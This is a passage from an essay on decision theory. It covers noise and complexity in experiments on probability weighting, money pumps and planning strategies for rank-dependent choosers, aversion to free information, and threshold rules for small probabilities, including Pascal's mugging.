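People often give a different answer when asked the same question again. Richard reanalyses an experiment in which 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university each made 70 choices. Those who played for real won more than half a week's salary on average. Five of the questions came up twice, and subjects gave the same answer only about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

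Noise on this scale affects conclusions about individuals. Richard warns that fitting every parameter separately for each person can make random errors look like differences in taste. He finds that assuming the same utility function for everyone does not reduce predictive accuracy, whereas assuming the same weighting function reduces it a lot. People seem to differ mainly in the height of the weighting curve, which for a neo-additive agent corresponds roughly to the balance between a and b.

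Near zero, errors can also produce apparent overweighting. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of $100 is worth $1 can understate its value by at most $1 but can overstate it by much more, so the average stated value will tend to exceed $1 even if nobody overweights anything. Near certainty, errors tend to pull the average down, because nobody can value a 99% chance of $100 at more than $100 without an obvious mistake. Tversky and Kahneman used medians, which are less vulnerable to this than means.

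Noise may also explain part of the common-ratio effect. In the second of Kahneman and Tversky's two problems, the difference in expected utility between the options is 450 times smaller than in the first. If people's errors stay the same size, a clear preference in the first problem becomes a nearly random choice in the second. For a group of identical choosers, this could reduce the share taking the 3,000 from 86% to about 50%, but not to the observed 27%. The share could fall further in a mixed group where most people slightly prefer the 3,000 and a minority strongly prefers the 6,000, because noise makes the majority's choices nearly random sooner than the minority's.

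Christina McGranaghan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 by asking subjects for valuations instead of choices. Subjects stated the prize that would make them indifferent, first at high probabilities and then at low ones. Random errors in these answers should average out, whereas errors in choices push the percentage choosing each option towards one half. With 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio preference. The same participants did show the common-ratio effect in some ordinary choices, as the noise explanation predicts. This undermines the inference from majority choices to a jump, or to any other shape of w. Some people may still have such preferences, since opposite tendencies can cancel in an average.

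### Complexity

A neo-additive line can also arise when people are unsure how to evaluate a lottery. Suppose someone finds it hard to work out how much weight to give a probability p, so she moves her answer towards a default weight d. If she puts a share λ on the default, her weight is (1 − λ)p + λd. With λ = 0.15 and d = 1/3, this is 0.05 + 0.85p, the example agent's function for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. At 0 and 1 she has nothing to work out, so she doesn't adjust her answer, and w jumps at both ends.

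Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber provided evidence for this kind of explanation in 2023. They asked subjects to value lotteries and then to say how sure they were of their valuations. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, so their weighting functions were flatter in the middle. Making the lotteries harder to evaluate had a similar effect. On this account, a and b measure how difficult the problem is for the person as well as how she feels about risk, and they should shrink if she gets help with the calculation. Neither of the earlier readings of a and b, as distrust of the odds or as a considered attitude to risk, implies this.

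In 2024, Ryan Oprea reported an experiment that compared lotteries with similar tasks that involved no risk. The lotteries were presented as sets of boxes containing different sums. In the riskless tasks, which he called mirrors, the subject received the average of the boxes for certain, so the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 was worth $2.50. Subjects nevertheless overvalued mirrors of unlikely prizes and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, often as strongly as they did the lotteries. Subjects who showed this pattern with mirrors also tended to show it with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

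In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied that many subjects had misunderstood the task. About three quarters had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median subject valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries in the usual inverse-S pattern. If confused subjects treated mirrors as lotteries, they would give similar answers to both tasks. The comment suggests that some probability weighting remains when people understand the task, but it doesn't rule out a role for complexity, because people who answer every comprehension question correctly are also likely to be better at averaging the boxes.

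### How well the data support each jump

The data give little support to a jump at zero. Continuous functions also explain why people overvalue 1% chances, and at smaller chances some people ignore the risk altogether. The rank test is stronger evidence against the neo-additive version, because it doesn't depend on extreme probabilities. If we accept the pooled results of Bernheim and colleagues, assume that w is straight between its ends and allow two standard errors, a can be at most about 0.015 and b at most about 0.03. The example agent's values are more than three times these limits. The limits apply to averages, so a minority of people could still have large jumps.

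People's behaviour seems to change abruptly near certainty, at least in many choices between a sure thing and a gamble. If a jump in a rank-dependent weighting function is the right description of this change, people should also give extra weight to the worst outcome when both options are risky, but the rank test found no sign of this. A dislike of lotteries with several outcomes, or of having to calculate, would explain an attachment to sure things without any appeal to ranks.

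These explanations make different predictions about how much people will pay for certainty. The example agent values a 99.9% chance of 100 at about 89.9 if the alternative outcome is 0, and at about 99.0 if it is 90, because the gap between the outcomes is smaller. Someone who simply dislikes having two possible outcomes rather than one would reduce the value of both lotteries by about the same amount. An experiment could compare the two cases using ordinary sums of money. The probability would have to be close to 1, but the experiment would not need probabilities ever closer to 1, as a test to distinguish a jump from a steep curve would.

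## How trades can exploit a rank-dependent chooser

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off whatever happens. The usual victim has preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. He starts with the contract for the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps. He ends up with the same contract and has lost $60.

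A rank-dependent chooser can't lose money in this way. The rule gives every lottery a single number, so the chooser's preferences can't form a cycle. If the chooser applies the rule to everything it holds taken together, each trade it accepts raises that number. The rule respects dominance, so a position that is worse than the starting one whatever happens has a lower number, and no series of accepted trades can lead to it.

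This protection can fail in two ways. The agent may value its bets separately, or it may learn something between trades, which changes the value of its position.

### Bets judged one at a time

Suppose the example agent owns two bets on the same coin toss. The first pays 100 on heads and the second pays 100 on tails, so together they pay 100 for certain. If the agent considers each bet alone, it values each at 0.05 × 100 + 0.85 × 50 = 47.5. It will then sell them for 47.5 each, giving up a sure 100 for 95. If it considered its total position, it would not sell the first bet for less than 52.5, because the sale would turn a sure thing into a gamble.

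The jump at zero leads to the opposite mistake. Take a draw with ten tickets, one of which wins 100. The agent values a single ticket at 13.5, so if it buys the tickets one at a time and judges each alone, it pays 135 for a sure 100. With n tickets it pays 5n + 85, which exceeds 100 as soon as there are more than three. The jump at one has the same effect on losses. If the agent is certain to lose 100 on one of the ten tickets but insures each ticket separately, it pays 18.5 per ticket, or 185 in all. (Rules that ignore small chances fail in the other direction when someone splits up a risk, as the next section explains.)

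These losses arise because the bets depend on one another. With utility equal to money, the example agent can value independent bets separately without harm, as it did with its raffle ticket and its insurance policy. Expected-utility maximisers can also suffer such losses. One whose utility is the square root of money, and who has no other wealth, values each of the two coin bets at 25. If it judges them one at a time, it sells both for a total of 50, although together they guarantee 100.

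Buchak accepts that her agents must not value parts of a gamble separately. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) explains that a gamble inside a larger one has no fixed value under her theory, because its contribution depends on the rest. An agent that adds up separate values gets the wrong answer by the theory's own standards. She denies that her agents are open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, though the philosopher James Joyce disputes her argument.

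The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses the same separate values to raise an objection that involves no trading. He treats the value an agent gives a bet as an estimate of what the bet will be worth, and measures the error by squaring the difference. An expected-value maximiser values each coin bet at 50, so its squared errors total 5,000 however the coin lands. The example agent values each at 47.5, so its squared errors total 5,012.5, a larger error either way. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that an agent's estimates can be dominated in this sense even if it never chooses a dominated option. This seems a good answer if the purpose of valuing an option is to choose well rather than to predict its payoff.

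Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that an agent can be exploited only if it decides separately on matters it could have decided jointly. Deciding jointly is fairly easy when several offers arrive at once, but much harder when they are spread over months or years, because the agent would have to settle its later choices in advance and then be sure of carrying them out.

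### A coin toss between two trades

Let A be a sure 100, and let B be a lottery that pays 115 with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing. The example agent values B at 98.6 and therefore prefers A. But it prefers a half chance of B, which it values at 52.2, to a half chance of A, which it values at 47.5. As in the earlier reversal between 99 and 100, the preference changes because the agent applies a penalty to any option that might pay nothing, and halving the chances exposes A to the penalty that B already had.

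Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it A if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A trader offers to replace the A on the ticket with B for a fee of 1. The agent accepts because it values the trade at 51.2 and its original ticket at 47.5. If the coin then lands heads, the agent holds B, and the trader offers to swap B back to A for another fee of 1. The agent accepts again because it prefers a sure 98 to B less the first fee, which it values at 97.6. It ends up with 98 on heads or −1 on tails, when it could have had 100 or 0 by keeping its original ticket.

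This agent is a *naive* chooser, one that ignores what it will do later. Gustafsson distinguishes two versions. A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only one. A naive chooser in his narrower sense compares complete plans and starts the best one without considering whether it will follow through. The best plan here is to take B and keep it, so this chooser also pays the first fee. If the coin lands heads, it abandons the plan and pays the second fee.

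A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and takes them into account by reasoning backwards from the last one, a method called *backward induction*. It would exchange B for A on heads, so accepting the first offer would leave it with either 98 or −1. It values that prospect at 46.0, less than the 47.5 its ticket is worth, so it declines. *Risk*, a textbook chapter, shows that foresight also protects an agent with circular preferences from the simple pump, but that a trader can still exploit such an agent by making the offers in a different order.

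### Paying to remove an option

The same is true of rank-dependent preferences. This time the ticket gives the agent B on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent knows that if the coin lands heads, someone will offer to swap its B for A at no charge. Before the toss, a trader offers to cancel that swap for 3.

| What the agent does | Heads, B pays | Heads, B fails | Tails | Value before the toss |
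|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing and keeps B | 115 | 0 | 0 | 52.2 |
| Pays 3 to cancel the exchange | 112 | −3 | −3 | 49.2 |
| Pays nothing and accepts the exchange | 100 | 100 | 0 | 47.5 |

The sophisticated chooser prefers the plan in the first row but predicts that it won't follow it. Once the coin has landed heads, it will prefer a sure 100 to B and accept the exchange. It therefore compares the second row with the third and pays the 3. It could have had the same ticket for free by declining the exchange, so it is 3 worse off whatever happens.

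This is Gustafsson's money pump for the independence axiom, with specific numbers. It works on any agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B but prefers a mixture of B and a third lottery C to the same mixture of A and C. Because the agent prefers the mixture with B by some margin, it will pay a small enough fee.

A jump at one makes the pump work even when the risks are tiny. Let A be a sure 90.01 and B an almost certain 100, and suppose the ticket pays off almost certainly instead of half the time. B is worth just under 90 to the agent, so it still prefers A. But the ticket is worth nearly 90 with B as the prize and only about 81 with A, so the agent would pay almost 9 to cancel the exchange. If the prizes are ten times larger, it would pay almost 90. With a continuous weighting function, the most the agent would pay shrinks towards zero as the two risks do.

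An agent with w(p) = p² escapes this pump if the third outcome is the worst one. Since (pq)² = p²q², mixing two simple bets with nothing never reverses its preference between them. But Gustafsson has another pump for people who make the Allais choices, and it also works on this agent. It uses two coins. If the first lands heads, the agent holds a half chance of A, and if it lands tails, the agent holds an even chance of B or 100. The second coin settles these half chances, but before it lands, the agent can pay 2 to make an exchange. After heads on the first coin, it can replace A with B. After tails, it can replace B with A, which gives it 98 for certain.

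| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 100 | 0 | B | 100 |
| Both exchanges | B less 2 | −2 | 98 | 98 |
| Pays 1 at the start to stop the exchanges | 99 | −1 | B less 1 | 99 |

The example agent would make either exchange when the time came, because 50.2 is better than 47.5 after heads and 98 is better than 94.7 after tails. But the second row contains the same prizes as the first in a different order, with 2 taken off each. Since the columns are equally likely, the agent initially regards the exchanges as a pure loss of 2 and pays 1 to prevent them. An agent with w(p) = p² does the same if the fees are below about 0.9. Gustafsson needs only one comparison between whole gambles here, that 1 off every prize is better than 2 off every prize. Buchak cannot object to that, because she accepts stochastic dominance.

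### What the loss proves

Paying the 3 isn't itself a mistake, because it leads to the better of the two outcomes the agent can bring about, given what it will do later. One might therefore say that the agent never really had the free ticket, because it couldn't ensure that it would refuse later. Gustafsson considers this reply for circular preferences and answers that he is criticizing the preferences, not the first choice, and that the agent can't secure the free ticket because of those preferences.

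This answer seems right, but it doesn't explain why preferences that lead to a loss in one contrived situation must be irrational. Gustafsson addresses this with the principle that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Someone who will never meet such a trader may see no reason to accept this. The principle fits the view that a money pump reveals a flaw already present in the preferences. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks preferences should be judged by how well they serve the agent in the situations it will actually face.

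Gustafsson also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. He calls this *decision-tree separability*, and the main replies to money pumps reject it. His remaining assumptions are weaker. The agent must understand the whole arrangement in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. It must also expect to choose rationally later, but only if it has chosen rationally up to then. Paying the fee ends the series, so Gustafsson doesn't need to assume that the agent would trust its own judgement after a mistake, as he would with some other pumps.

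Some critics say that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can trap an expected-utility maximiser too. Each offer adds a little to the agent's money, but an agent who accepts all of the infinitely many offers must return the gains and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth accepting on its own. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept them all, because if it were, it would see at the first offer that accepting leads to the penalty. Such an agent has to stop at some point and so forgoes a gain it could have had. But Gustafsson counts only paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, and the agent can avoid that.

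### Continuity and almost certain losses

Gustafsson's argument for the continuity axiom applies most directly to jumps. He describes two pumps, one for each way of violating the axiom, and both work on the example agent. It will pay almost 10 to make a nearly certain 100 certain, and almost 5 for any chance of 100, however small. In both cases the trader receives a fixed sum and gives up almost nothing on average.

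These trades are not strictly money pumps, because there is a tiny chance that paying the fee saves the agent from a loss or wins it a prize. Gustafsson therefore needs the stronger principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something that is almost certain to make no difference, when one could have refused to trade. He admits that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps, but he needs it because some preferences that violate continuity are immune to sure losses. Leximin, for example, satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so no series of trades leads an agent who follows it to a certain loss.

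The usual defence of violating continuity is that some outcomes are infinitely worse than others. A person who regards death as infinitely worse than missing a second chocolate bar has a reason to pay for any reduction in the risk of death. Gustafsson replies that such a person should pay any finite price for even the smallest reduction, which looks fanatical. The agent in the example can't use this defence, because it puts a finite value on every outcome. Someone who finds the small fixed payment reasonable has to defend the extra weight on the best and worst outcomes directly.

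These payments can add up. Suppose a trader offers the example agent tickets in 1,000 independent draws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of 100, at 4.99 a ticket. With utility equal to money, the agent values the whole set at 5,000.09 and buys it for 4,990. The chance that none of the tickets wins is 99.9%, and the average payout is 0.1. Insurance against 1,000 equally remote losses would sell for about twice as much. A bounded utility function would limit the total, but many small payments could still leave the agent much poorer. (A trader who could credibly threaten a remote disaster would have an even easier time, as a later section discusses.)

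Here the agent makes a single choice about its total position and never changes its mind, so it isn't helped by keeping to a plan or by the protection that kept it from trading in a circle. Plan-keeping, the most popular defence of rank-dependent choosers, therefore doesn't answer the objection to jumps, and can at best answer the money pumps for independence.

### Keeping to a plan

A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach most fully. In the case with the cancelled exchange, a resolute chooser decides at the start to keep B if the coin lands heads, and then does so, declining the sure 100. It pays nothing and holds a ticket worth 52.2 to it, while a sophisticated chooser pays 3 for a worse version of that ticket.

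It is hard to explain why the agent should decline the 100 when it now prefers it. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen thinks a plan can be a reasonable compromise from which the agent's earlier and later selves both gain, not that merely having made a plan obliges anyone to follow it. When the trader is present, the later self does benefit from being the kind of agent that keeps to its plans. After heads, the resolute agent holds B, worth 98.6, while an agent that couldn't keep to plans would have paid the 3 and would now hold something worth 95.6.

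But the compromise benefits both selves only if a trader offers to cancel the exchange. If nobody made that offer, an agent without resolve would take A, worth 100, after heads. The later self would then lose 1.4 by keeping to the plan, and only the earlier self would gain.

Gustafsson's objection applies even when the trader is present. To justify keeping to the plan, the agent compares B with what it would have had without the plan. After the coin lands heads, that comparison is no longer relevant, because the agent now has to choose between B and a sure 100, and it prefers the 100. He argues that choosing against its preferences is irrational if they take account of everything it cares about.

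A defender might instead say that making a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that after heads it does want B more. Gustafsson thinks a defender who says this concedes his point, because if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid a loss, there was something wrong with them. He takes the same view of an experimental finding that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely. If they escape by revising their preferences, he thinks they have recognized that the original ones were flawed, as his argument claims.

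A plan might also remove the agent's ability to do anything else. Gustafsson finds this implausible for ordinary decisions, since we can usually abandon a plan after making it. If the agent has a special way to bind itself, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, it has an option that was missing from the original problem. The trader can add a charge for using that option. If the charge is high enough, the agent will decline to pay it and will be left with the original problem.

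Rabinowicz has discussed elsewhere a more modest kind of resolution, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This helps agents that are indifferent between their options or can't compare them, but not the example agent, which strictly prefers A after heads.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects to an earlier step in the pumps, the assumption that after the coin lands heads, the agent evaluates A and B as if the toss had never happened. Machina thinks this begs the question against anyone who rejects independence. For such a person, the value of what happens on heads depends on what might have happened on tails, and there is no reason why that should stop when the coin lands. Having borne the risk of tails may affect what the agent wants now.

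His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother now considered only what could still happen, she would face her original problem again and want another toss, and the same would happen after every toss. She sensibly gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance.

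The example agent can follow Machina's advice by continuing to use the decision weights from before the toss. After heads, it still counts getting nothing on tails as a possible outcome, so it compares 52.2 with 47.5 and keeps B. It follows its plan without going against its preferences, and neither money pump for independence works against it.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her" are different outcomes. Once we describe them properly, the example doesn't support the idea that risks one has escaped still matter. The outcomes in the money pumps don't differ in this way. An agent could block the pump by describing its outcomes as "A, having abandoned my plan" and "B, having kept to it", but Gustafsson sees no reason to care about the plan for its own sake once the reasons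 for making it have gone. He also sees no reason to care about having been exploited, because by then the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

His first answer is convincing about the mother. Whether the second is convincing depends on why Bob gave extra weight to the worst outcome. In Buchak's account, he did so because he cares about what he would be left with if things went badly. Tails might have left him with nothing, but after heads that can no longer happen, so this concern seems to give him no reason to keep counting it. Someone who thinks, as Machina does, that the parts of a gamble can't be valued separately may reasonably disagree.

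Machina's approach has the odd consequence that a negligible danger, already past, can reverse the choice of an agent with jumps. Suppose that yesterday the example agent faced a one-in-a-billion chance of getting nothing, and escaped it. Today it must choose between A and B. If it still counts yesterday's risk, the possibility of getting nothing already lowers the value of both options, and it chooses B, valued at 98.6, over A, valued at 90. If it forgets yesterday's risk, it chooses A. The agent therefore needs a complete record of the dangers it has escaped and a rule for which of them belong to the present decision. With a continuous weighting function, such a remote risk would make almost no difference.

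In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that sophisticated and resolute choice can each vindicate her agents' behaviour over time, and she doesn't commit to either. The philosopher Rachael Briggs denies that sophisticated choice can. The pumps above support Briggs's view if it is irrational to end up with a dominated result that different choices would have avoided. If an agent only has to make the best of what it can bring about at each point, sophisticated choice does vindicate the behaviour.

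Rabinowicz draws a more moderate conclusion from exploitation arguments, that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it is going to make its decisions one by one. An agent that can settle its choices together, and rely on itself to carry them out, doesn't need the axioms to protect it from exploitation. On this view, how much an agent stands to lose by violating independence depends on how far ahead it can commit itself, which differs between people and might differ even more between automated systems.

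### Paying not to know

Even without a trader, a rank-dependent agent can be willing to pay to avoid learning something. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves that anyone with complete and transitive preferences who violates independence will turn down free information in some situation.

Suppose the example agent must choose between a half chance of A and a half chance of B, both settled by the same coin. If it chooses before seeing the coin, it takes the half chance of B, worth 52.2. Someone then offers to show it the coin first. If it looks, it has nothing to choose on tails, and on heads it will take A, the sure 100. Looking therefore leaves it with a half chance of A, worth 47.5. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and would pay up to about 4.7 not to look.

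The agent avoids seeing the coin because heads would make certainty available, and it would then give up too much for certainty by its present standards. Wakker sets aside other motives, such as fear of bad news or finding the information tiresome to think about, by assuming that the information changes only the probabilities.

An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. Free information can't lower its expected utility, because it can always ignore what it learns. A resolute rank-dependent chooser can do the same, taking B as planned after it sees heads. Machina's agent is also safe, because it still counts the risk of tails after seeing heads. Only the sophisticated chooser has a reason to avoid free information, because it can't rely on itself to ignore what it learns.

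The result also applies only to partial information. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that full information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak form of dominance. If the example agent could learn both how the coin lands and whether B would pay, it would take B when B pays 115 and A when it doesn't. This plan is worth 54.3 to the agent, so it would pay up to 2.1 for full information, though it would pay 4.7 to avoid partial information.

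One objection to Wakker's proof is that it presupposes its conclusion by assuming that the agent will approve in advance of its later choices. Wakker replies that he assumes only that the agent can foresee them. The agent knows that it will take the 100 after heads and wishes it wouldn't, but it cannot commit itself beforehand. He accepts that his argument may still look circular, because whenever someone has a reason to avoid information, he can say that the reason belongs in the description of the problem. He suggests that the argument could be read as a proposal about what decision theory should require.

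Defenders of the Allais choices can also reverse the argument. If it is reasonable to prefer a half chance of B to a half chance of A, and also to prefer A to B, then it is reasonable to avoid news that would turn the better gamble into the worse one. This defence is hardest to accept for an agent with a jump at one. In the earlier version with an almost certain ticket and an almost certain prize of 100, the agent would pay nearly 9 to avoid hearing that the ticket is good, although it was already almost sure of that.

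## Rules that ignore small chances

An agent with a jump at zero gives every possible prize a weight of at least a, however unlikely the prize is. The opposite policy is to give very unlikely outcomes no weight, as some people seem to do when they won't pay anything to insure against an unlikely loss. A *threshold rule* sets a level t, such as one in a million, and treats smaller chances as zero. In the rank-dependent formula, w stays at 0 until p reaches t. For the agent to ignore unlikely disasters as well as unlikely prizes, w must also reach 1 at p = 1 − t.

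### Dropping single outcomes

The simplest threshold rule does not depend on rank. The agent drops every outcome with a probability below t, scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and maximises expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this Naive Discounting.

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which this rule fails. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N, and you receive that many dollars. If N is two million, the average prize is about $1 million and the worst result is losing a dollar, so you should obviously play. But each number has a probability of less than one in two million, so with t at one in a million, the agent ignores every outcome and has nothing left to evaluate. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, attributes a similar objection to the economist Kenneth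 Arrow, who pointed out in 1951 that many unlikely outcomes can together account for all the probability.

The result also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Kosonen notes that human extinction from some cause this century may be likely enough to count, while extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is not, although the first is made up of outcomes like the second. One remedy is to treat two outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them, but this doesn't help with Pruss's game, where every number pays a different sum. The philosopher Nicholas Smith, who in 2014 defended ignoring small probabilities, requires t to be no higher than the probability of the likeliest outcome. This prevents the rule from ignoring every outcome in the game, but it makes t depend on how the outcomes are divided.

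Kosonen also shows that the agent may prefer a dominated lottery. Suppose t is an unrealistic 3%, and there are 100 equally likely tickets. Lottery A pays 10 on tickets 1–50, 100 on ticket 51 and nothing on the rest. Lottery B is the same except that ticket 50 pays 100 instead of 10. In both lotteries the prize of 100 is too unlikely to count, so the agent strikes it out. That leaves A with 50 winning tickets out of 99, worth 5.05, and B with 49 out of 98, worth 5. The agent chooses A, although B pays more on ticket 50 and the same on every other ticket.

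An agent might ignore unlikely *states* of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. If it divides the world into states anew for each pair of options, its preferences can form a cycle. Let the threshold t be 2%, and suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100.

- Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B pays $10 for certain.
- Option C pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

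The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count. It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of $1,000. It also prefers C to A. These two options differ on number 2 but not on number 1, so the agent treats the two numbers as separate states, ignores both, and compares $1 with nothing. These preferences form a circle, as did those of Gustafsson's academic with his three contracts. Comparing every option with the status quo removes the circle but brings back the violation of dominance.

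### Cutting off the tails

No rank-dependent rule can ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold t, whatever its rank. If w gave these outcomes no weight, raising p by half of t would never raise w, from any starting point. Enough of these steps would take p from 0 to 1 with w still at 0, but w(1) has to be 1. A rank-dependent agent can therefore ignore unlikely outcomes only at certain places in the ranking, most naturally the top and the bottom.

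Kosonen discusses two ways to ignore small chances. One is Tail Discounting, which she credits to Beckstead and Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability t from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. This gives a weighting function with no jumps, where w(p) is 0 for p up to t, (p − t)/(1 − 2t) for p from t to 1 − t, and 1 above that.

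The other, Stochastic Discounting, treats gains and losses from a neutral point separately, as cumulative prospect theory does. For gains, w(p) is 0 when p is below t and equals p otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to t when p reaches t. For losses, the same function applies to the chance of doing at least as badly. The table shows what each agent would pay for a chance of 1 billion, with t at one in a million and utility equal to money.

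| Chance of 1 billion | Example agent | Cut with a jump | Cut without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58,500,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,999,020 |
| Two in a million | 50,001,700 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 50,000,850 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 in a million | 50,000,765 | 0 | 0 |

The jump at t exposes the agent to a version of the continuity pump. The agent would pay nearly 1,000 to raise its chance of winning the prize from just below one in a million to one in a million, and more for a larger prize. Without the jump, it would pay only a tiny amount for a tiny improvement in its chance of winning a given prize.

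Both versions handle the 100 tickets correctly and don't depend on how anyone divides the outcomes, since splitting an outcome doesn't change the order. But w is flat in places, which always allows the agent to be indifferent between a lottery and one that dominates it. For example, a 0.9-in-a-million chance of 1 billion dominates getting nothing, but the agent values both at zero. Kosonen's versions avoid this by breaking ties with expected utility, ignoring no outcomes. She shows that, with this tie-break, ignoring unlikely outcomes violates the continuity axiom even if w has no jump.

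Cutting the tails removes extreme outcomes, which are not necessarily the unlikely ones. Kosonen points out that early human extinction might be very improbable and still count in full. Extinction lies in the middle of the distribution if there is a substantial chance of a better future and a substantial chance of a worse one, say because of widespread suffering.

### Pascal's mugging

The main argument for threshold rules comes from a story that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, based on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks Pascal for a small sum and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is true, paying has an expected gain of a thousand happy days. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise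 more. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility eventually has to pay, unless the probability it assigns to the promises falls as fast as they grow.

The example agent is much easier to rob. Its probability weighting jumps at zero, so the stranger wouldn't need to promise it an astronomical reward. Threats work even better. If the stranger might cause a loss of 1,000,000, and paying would remove the risk entirely, the agent would pay 100,000 however unlikely it thought the loss was.

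An agent with a threshold rule keeps its money, whatever the stranger promises or threatens, as long as it thinks the chance that he will do what he says is below t. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that in some situations expected-utility maximisers will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death, and that we should therefore treat very small probabilities as zero. Smith claims only that we are permitted to do so. The idea dates back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game and suggested ignoring its least likely results. Under the version of the rule with a jump, the game is worth 21 when t is one in a million.

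Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason, which is that we rarely have enough evidence to say what a very small probability is. Someone who gives the stranger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being honest could just as well have said one in a quintillion, and it seems odd to let that choice decide what to do. This is a good reason to distrust calculations about muggers, but a much weaker reason to ignore small chances that we can calculate, such as the chance of winning a raffle or of two well-tested valves failing together.

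Tail-cutting doesn't always protect against the mugger. Kosonen imagines someone who already thinks they have a reasonable chance of going to heaven. For this person, a thousand quadrillion happy days is not in the tail that gets ignored, so a slight increase in the chance of getting them counts in full. A variant that measures each option's gains and losses from the status quo would ignore the offer, but Kosonen argues that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

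### Choosing the threshold

The proposed thresholds vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, a danger that sensible men of that age ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, though he thinks each person may choose their own, within reason. The choice makes a modest difference to the value of the St Petersburg game, which is 15 with Buffon's threshold and 52 with Monton's. It matters much more for risks to life, because Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's.

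Experiments don't settle the matter either. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, asked people what they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Offers were the same for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, and Neugebauer concludes that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less. In two follow-up studies the threshold was about 1/16. But Tversky and Kahneman's students overvalued 1% chances, so people don't always neglect chances that small. Neugebauer's participants may instead have stopped thinking about the later tosses.

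Razdan tries to derive a threshold for automated agents from their own reliability, arguing that an agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a breakdown in its own reasoning, from a hardware fault or deception for instance, because a breakdown would always explain the evidence better. But a hypothesis that starts out less likely than a breakdown can still be the better explanation. Before a lottery with 14 million possible results, any particular result is less likely than a misprint in tomorrow's newspaper. We still believe the result we read there, because a misprint could have produced any of millions of others. The proposal would also let less reliable agents ignore larger chances of disaster. An agent that breaks down once in a thousand decisions could ignore a one-in-two-thousand chance.

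A threshold rule has problems on both sides of t, wherever t is set. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must be reckless, giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something enormous, or timid, passing up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or else must allow intransitive preferences. A threshold rule is timid at t, because no increase in a prize makes up for its chance falling below t. Just above t, an agent with unbounded utility is nearly as reckless as before. If t is one in a million, the agent will give up any sure good for a two-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften this problem, but a mugger who seems slightly more credible than the threshold requires can still take everything the agent has.

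### A plan nobody should keep

Tail-cutting violates independence because mixing a gamble with something else shrinks its probabilities and can push some below t. This is Kosonen's main example with a larger prize. Let A be nothing for sure, and let B be an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $1 million. Any sensible agent prefers A. Now suppose t is 1%, and the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1,000 and a 2% chance of facing A or B.

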